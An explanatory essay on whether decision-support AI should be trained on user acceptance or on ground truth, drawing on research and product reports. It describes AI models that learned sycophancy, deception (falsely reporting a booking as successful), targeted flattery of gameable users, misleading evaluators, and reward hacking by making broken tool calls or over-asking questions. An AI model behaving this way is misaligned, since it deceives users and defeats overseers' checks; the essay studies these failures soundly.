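# Training Decision-Support AI on Ground Truth Rather Than on Human Acceptance

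## What can an AI adviser be trained on?

A decision-support system is software that advises a person who makes the final decision. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a model makes a prediction, the software turns it into a recommendation, and the user weighs it and accepts or rejects it. Developers who build such a system with machine learning have to choose whether to reward advice that people take or advice that turns out to be correct. These are often the same, since people generally prefer good advice to bad. When they differ, a system rewarded for acceptance can get better at winning agreement without getting better at its task.

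Medicine has many such systems. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, covers tools ranging from drug-interaction alerts to ranked lists of treatments. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial with 106,000 women in which software gave each mammogram (a breast X-ray) a risk score, used the score to assign it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious findings for them.

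In code review, programmers check a proposed change before merging it into a shared program. An AI reviewer reads the change and might comment that a function will crash if given an empty list. The programmer then fixes the code or ignores the comment. In intelligence analysis, the advice is often a number. An analyst asks how likely two countries are to sign a ceasefire by the end of March, the system answers 30%, and the analyst decides what to tell the minister.

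### Labels and rewards

Developers tune these systems in two main ways. The first is supervised learning, in which they train the model on examples that come with answers. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a label as the "answer" or "result" part of an example. For a mammogram, the label might be "cancer" or "no cancer", stored as 1 or 0. Suppose the model gives a 0.3 probability of cancer to an image with the label 1. The training program computes a loss, a number that measures how far the prediction is from the label. With squared loss, that is (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. If the prediction for that image rises to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.16. Over many thousands of images, the model learns whatever patterns predict the labels. The procedure doesn't check whether the labels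 are correct, so wrong labels affect the model in the same way as correct ones.

The second way is reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a score, called the reward, for what it did, but no example answer to copy. Google Cloud's *What is reinforcement learning?* gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for winning the game and learns over repeated play which moves tend to lead to a win. The training program lets the model vary its actions somewhat at random, records the reward for each, and makes the high-scoring actions more likely.

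Labels and rewards can both be based on either ground truth or human acceptance. For example, a label can record that a biopsy found cancer or that the radiologist agreed with the software.

### Acceptance signals and ground truth

An acceptance signal is any record of whether the user took the advice or liked it, such as a click, an override, a code change, or a thumbs-up. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, in the documentation of the reinforcement learning software framework RLinf, describes a simple example. A code editor suggests the next piece of code and reports an acceptance if the programmer presses Tab. If the programmer types something else or does not press Tab within ten seconds, the editor reports a rejection, even if the programmer was only looking away.

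Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company behind the code editor Cursor turns this kind of record into a reward. Their simplified version gives 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

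so the model does best by speaking up whenever p is above 25% and staying silent otherwise. The reward that Cursor really uses also takes account of the size of the suggestion and a few other things, but the principle is the same.

The only variable in the formula is p, the probability of acceptance. A faulty suggestion that looks fine might have a 60% chance of acceptance, and a correct one that looks odd might have a 20% chance. Their expected rewards would be 0.35 and −0.05, so a model that maximizes this reward would show the faulty code and withhold the correct code.

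This matters less for Cursor than it might seem, because the model's stated job is to predict what the programmer will do next, and pressing Tab is close to a direct measure of that. A comment about a bug or a mark on a mammogram makes a claim about something other than the user. In those cases, acceptance is what Google's glossary calls a proxy label, a stand-in for a label that is missing from the data. The glossary's example is counting people with umbrellas to tell whether it is raining, which works badly where people carry umbrellas against the sun.

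Ground truth is the fact the advice was about, established independently of whether the user agreed with the advice. Google's entry for the term defines it as "Reality" and gives the example of a model that predicts whether a first-year student will graduate within six years, where the ground truth is whether the student did. Many people in the field use the term more loosely. TDWI's *What Is Ground Truth?* (2026), an introduction for people who work with data, defines it as the label attached to each training example. Under that definition, a radiologist's click becomes ground truth as soon as someone saves it in the label column. The strict sense is more useful here because it distinguishes the fact from the user's acceptance of the advice.

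### The four cases

Advice can be right or wrong, and the user can accept or reject it.

| Case | Example | Training on acceptance | Training on ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | The system marks a spot on a mammogram. The radiologist orders a biopsy, which finds cancer. | Reward | Reward |
| Right and rejected | An AI reviewer warns that a change will crash on an empty list. The programmer dismisses the comment, and the program later crashes on an empty list. | No reward | Reward |
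| Wrong and accepted | The system gives a 90% chance that a government will fall by June. The analyst adopts the figure, and the government survives. | Reward | No reward |
| Wrong and rejected | The system marks a harmless cyst as suspicious. The radiologist overrules it, and later tests find no cancer. | No reward | No reward |

The targets differ in the two middle rows, which researchers call under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) and over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice). In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Eight measured how often users agreed with the AI, which they point out cannot show whether the agreement was appropriate. Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice, 70 right and 30 wrong, and the user accepts 80. The user may have accepted all 70 right pieces and 10 wrong ones, or 50 right pieces and all 30 wrong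 ones. The acceptance log records 80 acceptances in both cases. It also counts the many occasions when the user had already reached the same answer and the advice changed nothing.

A single miss does not prove that the forecast in the third row was bad, since a 90% forecast should fail one time in ten. Developers judge probabilities over many forecasts, using a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe.

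The two disagreements can also differ greatly in how much harm they cause. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots (2025)* considers ASHAs, community health workers in India, who ask a chatbot medical questions. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, her supervisors and her peers, while a worker who acts on an incorrect one may give the wrong dose. Rewarding the system for acceptance therefore rewards the more dangerous error. In other settings, rejecting a correct answer can be more dangerous. For example, a radiologist who dismisses a correct mark may leave a cancer untreated.

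### Expert opinion, satisfaction and good decisions

People often mistake other things for ground truth, most often an expert's opinion. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, so a label based on their reading reflects real expertise. In the standard-screening arm of MASAI, doctors found 93 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round. The arm with AI support had 82. Labels taken from the screening result alone would mark all these women as healthy. Some of the tumours may have grown after the mammogram, so the figures are not an exact count of reading errors. Lund University could report them only after every participant had completed two years of follow-up, in December 2025. Expert readings are good evidence, but a system trained only on them will also learn the mistakes that experts share.

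The user's later satisfaction is further from ground truth. A programmer may be grateful for a comment that led them to spend an hour fixing a bug that never existed. Asking for the rating a week later gives the programmer more time to discover the mistake, but the rating is still an acceptance signal.

A good final decision is not ground truth about the advice either. Raees and Papangelis list eight combinations of correct and incorrect first judgments by the user, advice from the AI, and final decisions. These include a user who decides correctly after a wrong first judgment and wrong advice, and one who decides incorrectly after a correct first judgment and correct advice. Sixteen of the 22 experiments measured the accuracy of the final decision, which is a sensible measure of the person and the software together. As a reward for the software alone, it credits the software for the user's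 skill and penalizes it for the user's mistakes. A decision can also be reasonable when the advice behind it was mistaken, as when a doctor orders a biopsy of a worrying spot that proves harmless.

### Sycophancy, persuasion, reward hacking and automation bias

Sycophancy is telling users what they already believe or want to hear, at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives a simple example in which a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees. Most cases are harder to spot. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a response is sycophantic if the user gives some cue about a belief or preference, the response shifts towards that cue, and the shift makes the response less accurate, less cautious or less likely to correct the user. By this test, politeness and honest agreement are not sycophantic, but an omission can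 be. For example, if a programmer writes "I've checked this, it's safe" and the AI reviewer drops a warning it would otherwise have given, the reviewer is being sycophantic even though it has said nothing false.

Persuasion means changing what users believe or do. An adviser that never changed anybody's mind would be useless, so persuasion is harmful here only when it works as well for wrong advice as for right advice.

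A sycophantic system follows the user's view, while a persuasive system changes it. Suppose a radiologist is convinced that a spot is harmless. The sycophantic system agrees. The persuasive system calls the spot suspicious and argues until the radiologist agrees. In both cases, the log records an acceptance.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy and persuasion together in an experiment with 616 people. Most of them talked aloud for up to 12 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. When the researchers told the model to hold one of those positions, people's opinions moved towards it. The model was also sycophantic in nearly every conversation, flattering users or softening its disagreement until it hardly counted as a challenge. This sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation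 but was not associated with how far their opinions moved. That fits the idea that sycophancy and persuasion are separate, but the evidence is limited because there were few conversations without sycophancy for comparison. The topic also has no ground truth, so the experiment cannot show whether wrong advice persuades as well as right advice.

Reward hacking is scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. When the signal is acceptance, sycophancy and harmful persuasion are both ways to do this, but so is giving only advice that is easy to accept. An AI reviewer could comment only on spelling mistakes, which programmers nearly always fix, and avoid comments on serious bugs, which might be rejected. Hacking can occur with other rewards too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, exploited loopholes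 in 0.6% of cases, against 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version tuned by reinforcement learning. The survey treats this comparison within one model family as only suggestive. A reward based on ground truth can also have loopholes if the truth is poorly checked.

Automation bias is a user's tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. It adds that the bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has no time to consider other information. If a system is rewarded when users accept its advice, some wrong advice will therefore earn a reward even if the system neither flatters nor argues.

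### Why developers use acceptance anyway

Acceptance signals cost almost nothing to collect, since users produce them in the course of their work. They are also plentiful and quick to arrive. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's suggestion model handles over 400 million requests a day. The company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of the model and collect the data for the next round of training, a cycle no hospital could match using confirmed diagnoses. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

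Ground truth can take years to become available. It takes six years to learn whether a student graduated within six years, and it took two to count the interval cancers in MASAI. Sometimes it never becomes available. A radiologist who dismisses a mark does not order the biopsy that would have shown whether it was cancer, and a bug may go unnoticed for years in code that nobody runs. If a government acts on a forecast of war and no war follows, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the action prevented the war.

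## Does training on acceptance produce persuasion or sycophancy?

Training on acceptance can produce both persuasion and sycophancy. In experiments, models trained on approval have flattered users, nudged them towards bad decisions and lied to them, and a reward based on user approval may have helped make ChatGPT sycophantic in 2025. Other models trained on approval simply got better at their task. Much depends on whether the people giving approval can tell good advice from bad, and whether the developer rewards advice people like or advice they follow.

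### What the reward pays for

Under Cursor's simplified reward, a suggestion is worth showing when its chance of acceptance, p, is above 25%. That threshold is a design choice. If a developer gives a for an acceptance and takes away b for a rejection, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

ap − b(1 − p) = (a + b)p − b,

which is positive when p is greater than b/(a + b). Cursor's numbers give 0.25/(0.75 + 0.25), or 25%. A developer who wanted fewer interruptions could raise b to 0.75 and get a threshold of 50%. No choice of a and b makes the reward depend on whether the code works.

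Jackson and colleagues treat a low accept rate as a sign of incorrect suggestions, which is reasonable for a tool that only predicts what the programmer will do next. If the 21% drop in suggestions and the 28% rise in the accept rate are relative changes over the same amount of work, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), and the accept rate rose because the tool stopped showing suggestions they would have rejected. I see no sign of persuasion in these results, and a suggestion of half a line of code leaves little room for it.

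Reinforcement learning on user acceptance is riskier when the advice consists of sentences. According to Jackson and colleagues, the rival tool GitHub Copilot in 2022 used a separate model to score each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. It hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. This kind of filter can only withhold advice, and Cursor wanted to change the suggestions themselves, so it used reinforcement learning. In an adviser that writes explanations, the same method can change the wording, the emphasis or the conclusion. If a more confident phrasing turns up by chance and users accept it more often, training makes that phrasing more common, even if the model has no intention to persuade.

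### A change of wording

Suppose that half of an AI code reviewer's findings are right. When the reviewer uses plain wording, programmers accept 70% of the right findings and 20% of the wrong ones. When it uses confident wording, they accept 90% and 70%. For every 100 findings, this gives:

| | Plain wording | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right findings that programmers accept | 35 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
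| Wrong findings that programmers accept | 10 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Total acceptances | 45 | 80 |
| Wrong findings as a share of acceptances | 22% | 44% |
| Average reward under Cursor's formula | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Average reward at 1 for right, 0 for wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Acceptance rises from 45% to 80% of findings, while the wrong findings that programmers accept rise from 10% to 35% of all findings. Per 100 findings, 25 of the 35 extra acceptances are mistakes. A reward for correctness is the same for both wordings, so it doesn't favor either.

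Confident wording also gives the reviewer a reason to show findings it doubts. In plain wording, a wrong finding has a 20% chance of acceptance, which is below Cursor's threshold, and an expected reward of −0.05. A reviewer that could identify its doubtful findings would therefore get more reward by withholding them. In confident wording, the same finding has a 70% chance of acceptance and an expected reward of 0.45, so the reviewer gets more reward by showing it. Confident wording mostly removes the rough check on correctness that the programmers' scepticism had provided.

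Confident wording might still leave the programmers better off. They fix 10 more real bugs and chase 25 more false ones, which is a net gain if fixing a real bug helps them more than 2.5 times as much as chasing a false one hurts them. But confident wording gets more reward whether or not there is a net gain. It even gets more reward than the most useful policy, which is to word correct findings confidently and wrong ones plainly. That policy would get only 55 acceptances, compared with 80 for wording everything confidently.

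### Silence, easy points and echoes

An adviser can also score well by saying less. Suppose a reviewer detects a real but subtle timing bug, and programmers believe such warnings only 15% of the time. Cursor's formula gives the warning an expected reward of −0.10 and silence a reward of 0. The reviewer would therefore learn not to report the bugs that programmers are least able to see for themselves.

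An adviser can also win acceptance by choosing easy points. An adviser to intelligence analysts, for example, could stick to forecasts that nobody disputes, such as that two friendly countries will not go to war this week. Undisputed forecasts usually come true, so rewarding accuracy doesn't fix this by itself. Somebody other than the adviser also has to pick the questions.

The third route is to echo the user. Suppose the analyst answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the adviser answers 90% correctly, with independent errors. They agree on 74% of questions (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). If the analyst accepts all advice that agrees with her and half the advice that doesn't, the adviser's acceptance rate is 74% + 13%, or 87%. An adviser that infers her answer and repeats it has an acceptance rate of 100%, but it is right only 80% of the time and she learns nothing from it.

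### What human judgments reward

These examples depend on people accepting some wrong advice because of how it sounds. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this tendency in data that the AI company Anthropic used for training. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people to compare pairs of replies, train a preference model to predict which reply people will choose, and use its predictions as the reward. The reward is therefore an indirect signal of acceptance.

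The researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 of these comparisons on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature raised the chance that people preferred a reply. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest features, but even the strongest changed that chance by only about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful replies, so the data rewarded both sycophancy and honesty.

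"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023, on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a well-written reply that endorsed the misconception above a curt correction 95% of the time. The curt correction said only that the claim didn't seem right, so this figure makes the problem sound worse than it is. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher. On the hardest misconceptions, however, it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also preferred explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had no pride at stake, but they couldn't check the claims online.

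Optimizing for this preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. The researchers generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and kept the one the preference model scored highest. This reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured: agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, repeated mistakes about poems became more common, and so did feedback slanted towards the user's tastes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must also have contributed.

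The clearest comparison with ground truth came from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For each of the hardest misconceptions, the researchers drew 4,096 replies from it and used a judge to pick the best. About 75% of the chosen replies were sycophantic when the judge was Claude 2's preference model, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. The chatbots in the study are now outdated, but the finding about the comparisons concerns people's preferences, which have probably changed less.

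### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the feedback is much easier to exploit. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot that had already been safety-trained. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot to produce more of what these users liked, collected new conversations, and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

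The same training method produced deception, persuasion and sycophancy, depending on what earned approval. In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket but could not see that the booking software had failed. They tended to rate the chatbot lower when it reported the error. After training, it often told them that the booking had succeeded, or discouraged them from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree with even extreme opinions.

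Most people probably wouldn't reward such behaviour, so the researchers also varied the share of users who did. In this version, users discussed problems such as drug use with the chatbot as if it were a therapist. Most rewarded sound advice, while a minority of "gameable" users rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background details and encouraged them, while it still gave everyone else sound advice.

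An invented example shows why a small minority of gameable users is enough for training to favour flattering them. Suppose ordinary users approve of 80% of honest replies and 40% of flattering ones, while gameable users approve of 30% and 90%. If 2% of users are gameable, a model that is honest with everybody gets 79.0% approval, one that flatters everybody gets 41.0%, and one that flatters only the gameable users gets 80.2%. Training can reinforce selective flattery because it gains 1.2 points over honesty, but a developer watching average approval would see only a slight improvement.

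The obvious remedies worked badly. Mixing in ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the ticket-booking chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then did more to put users off travelling. Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests often showed no change after the training, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores matched the original chatbot's.

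The study's main weakness is that no real person took part. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the users exploitable, and they call the setting about harmful choices unrealistic. Their results show what training does with exploitable feedback, but not how much of it real users give. They also point out that a chatbot usually knows nothing about the paid evaluator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that evaluators share. A user's messages, however, reveal what that user wants to hear.

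### More convincing, but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on stand-ins for human approval and then tested them on real people. In one task, models chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for their choice. The two rewards for this task came from a preference model built on general chatbot ratings and another built on judgments of similar arguments. The other task was programming. Human evaluators in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

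They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
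| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved in any of the three. On the passages, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In programming, it wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to read, so they relied on their own tests, which the code often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, yet only the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

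### When the evaluator can see the evidence

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found problems in the code for this experiment, which had looked like the best evidence that ordinary approval training makes models misleading. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the experiment cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 482. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The model that supplied the reward saw no passage, so it could judge whether an argument sounded good but could not check whether it was true. The three limit their criticism to this experiment. They accept that training on user feedback can teach models to mislead, and Carroll was also a lead researcher on the simulated-user study.

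They fixed the version that used general ratings by giving both models the full passages, switching to a newer model and letting it reason before it answered. Training on approval then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and used no human evaluators. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, whereas in the original it had fallen. So the missing text explains why the model learned so little, but it may not explain all of the original result. In the programming task, the setup cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answer length, which may have encouraged dense code. The original researchers replied that they had restricted the information on purpose, because real evaluators can't check everything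 either.

The original experiment is now weak evidence about how large companies train chatbots, but it may be a better guide to some decision-support systems. A radiologist reading the software's advice has not yet seen the biopsy, and an analyst reading a coup forecast cannot look up the result. When both models had the full passage, finding the correct answer was a good way to earn approval, but when neither the adviser nor the user has the deciding facts, there is more reward for sounding right than for being right.

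### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o to ChatGPT users and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

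OpenAI believes that several changes combined to cause the sycophancy. Besides using the ratings, it had changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It also says the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI had the data to make this assessment, but it published no comparison with the same update minus the ratings. The incident is therefore good evidence that an acceptance signal can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, though only weak evidence of how much it contributed.

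OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users come to regret advice they liked at first. But long-term satisfaction is still an acceptance signal, and it will miss errors that users never discover.

### Broken commands and cautious questions

Cursor has trained Composer, an AI agent that edits code on a programmer's instructions, using reactions from the agent's users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how they collect these reactions, turn them into rewards, update the model, check it against their own tests and release it, sometimes repeating the cycle every five hours. They report two cases of reward hacking.

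In the first, Composer issued deliberately broken commands. It does much of its work through tool calls, which are commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding every example with an invalid call, so when Composer was likely to fail a task, it could avoid the risk of a negative reward by making a broken call instead of a proper attempt. Cursor solved this by counting broken calls as failures.

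In the second, Composer asked questions when it should have been editing. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the programmer to clarify the request. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward never discouraged asking too often, and the rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the formula.

Both cases are forms of staying silent, not sycophancy or persuasion. The model avoids a bad score by not doing the work, and a developer who looked only for flattery or overconfidence would miss this.

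### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because it can exploit any flaw in how the company collects reactions and turns them into rewards. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with. Cheating on a benchmark raises the model's score, whereas real users have work to finish and are "less forgiving", so each attempted hack alerts the company to a flaw, much as a bug report would.

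Composer's history gives this limited support. Cursor was discarding the examples with broken calls, so users' opinions of those calls could not affect the reward. Cursor caught the excessive questions through its own monitoring, while the reward was still encouraging them. Engineers found and fixed both problems.

The GPT-4o update is a harder test, and the result is mixed. Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small group of users seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the two groups, and it went with the users. After the full release, OpenAI needed about two days of monitoring to see that something was wrong, and user feedback helped to expose the fault.

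Cursor's argument is strongest for mistakes that show up quickly. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is long enough for a programmer to discover that the program no longer runs, but not that it has a security hole. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, this training produced modest improvements: the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Persistence is a better measure than a click because programmers tend to remove code that fails, but code with a hidden bug persists too. This limitation would matter more for Bugbot, Cursor's AI code reviewer, which is meant to find hidden bugs.

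Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is correct, but the dispute is about whether the reward captures what users want.

### What people like and what they follow

Three experiments from 2026 measured how people react to different kinds of advice. None involved training on acceptance, but the results give some idea of what an acceptance reward would encourage.

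*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 widely used models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Some imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply, while others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The chatbot either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it.

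People rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments that didn't vary the supposed author of the replies, they also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were 13% more willing to return to it. In all three experiments, they became surer that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. If users' thumbs-up ratings reflect how good they think a reply is, a reward based on those ratings would push a model towards endorsement. But the experiments lacked a neutral condition, so some of the difference may reflect dislike of being told off. A forum's verdict on a quarrel also isn't ground truth in the strict sense.

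Persuasion gave a less dramatic result. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Some also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

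The explanations did not significantly change the accuracy of people's decisions. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction, and mild persuasion had a similar but statistically weaker effect. The extra reliance seemed to come largely from cases where the AI was wrong, although this finding was exploratory. The wording example shows the same pattern on a larger scale, but here a neutral explanation was enough to cause it. Extreme persuasion did not raise reliance any further. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to become suspicious. Most users of a forecasting system would not get that chance for months.

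*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) found that people changed their rankings more often when an AI framed its arguments around their personal circumstances and values. The 240 participants ranked three anonymized drug-company stocks, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of what the participant thought. For some participants it used the personal framing, with the same evidence and the same recommended ranking. This raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and the changes tended to move towards the AI's recommendation. Matching the AI's conversational style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on decisions.

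The stocks had no correct order, so the experiment can't show that people ended up with worse investments. But the researchers assigned the recommendations without regard to merit, so the added influence cannot have come from better advice. Participants who received the tailored arguments said they felt more influenced, yet Rahman and colleagues detected no difference in participants' ratings of the AI's correctness, trustworthiness, likeability or quality.

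Those results suggest that different acceptance signals would encourage different faults. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, users gave higher ratings when they were endorsed, so a reward based on thumbs-up ratings is more likely to produce sycophancy. Tailoring the arguments changed users' decisions but not their ratings, so a thumbs-up reward would do little to encourage tailoring, while a reward for getting users to adopt the recommendation would encourage it. This distinction is consistent with Frantzi and colleagues' finding that sycophancy was not associated with how far people's opinions moved. None of these experiments trained a model on the reactions it recorded, so the prediction still needs a direct test, with one adviser trained on ratings and another on whether people follow its advice.

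## How is an adviser trained on what turned out to be true?

To train an adviser on ground truth, a developer collects cases in which somebody has established the facts, labels each case with the correct answer, and rewards the adviser for matching it. If the answers are probabilities, the reward should come from a proper scoring rule, so that overstating certainty lowers the adviser's expected reward. But good labels are expensive and sometimes wrong, and the reward usually doesn't depend on the wording around the answer.

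### Where the labels come from

| Source of the label | Delay | Cost | Typical error | Who could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcome, such as whether a government fell by June | Days to years | Low if somebody already records the outcome, high if patients need follow-up | People drop out of follow-up, or the question was vague | Anyone who acts on the advice |
| Independent test, such as a biopsy | Days to weeks | High, and sometimes painful for the patient | The needle misses the tumour | Whoever decides which patients to test |
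| Panel that judges the case without seeing the AI's advice | Weeks to years | Many hours of experts' time | Mistakes that the experts share | Whoever picks the panel and its evidence |
| Error planted on purpose, such as a bug added to working code | None | Moderate, since somebody has to invent each error | Planted errors differ from natural ones | Whoever plants them |
| Check run by computer, such as a software test | Seconds to hours | Low once somebody has written the check | The check covers too little | The author of the check, and the adviser if it can reach the files |

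Developers can work around the delays by training on old cases whose outcomes are already known. A hospital with mammograms from 2020 can look up which of the women have since been diagnosed with cancer. One drawback is that old images may come from old scanners. A language model's earlier training text may also include how an old crisis ended, which is a particular worry for developers who train models on resolved forecasts.

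No single source covers every case, so developers combine several. Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy, summarizes how the maker of one cancer-detection device established the truth. A case counted as cancer only if a biopsy had proved it. Benign cases needed a biopsy or follow-up imaging, and negative cases needed follow-up imaging. This compromise is sensible because doctors would not biopsy a patient with nothing to sample, but it makes the "cancer" labels more certain than the "no cancer" labels.

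Medical labels can also be wrong more often for some groups of patients than for others. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to evaluate medical AI, warns that a model may look inaccurate for a group of patients whom doctors have underdiagnosed. If the group gets fewer biopsies, some of its cancers never enter the record, and a model that detects them appears to be raising false alarms.

Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by planting errors, because they then know the answer in advance. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that criticizes code, on bugs that people had inserted. But the developer knows only about the planted bugs, so if the model reports one that was already there, the report counts as a mistake unless somebody checks it.

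Computer checks are better at proving that an error exists than at ruling errors out. If a reviewer predicts that a program will crash on an empty list and it does, the reviewer was right. But a program that passes every test may still contain a bug that no test looks for.

### Scoring a probability

Once the label exists, the developer uses it to score the adviser's prediction. The squared loss in the earlier mammogram example, which forecasters call the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule. If an adviser reports a probability q, its loss is (1 − q)² when the event happens and q² when it doesn't.

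Suppose the adviser believes that a ceasefire has a 70% chance. If it reports 70%, it expects a loss of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

If it reports certainty, it loses nothing when the ceasefire happens and 1 when it doesn't, so its expected loss is 0.30. Understating doesn't help either, since a report of 50% has an expected loss of 0.25. For any belief p, the expected loss is

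(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

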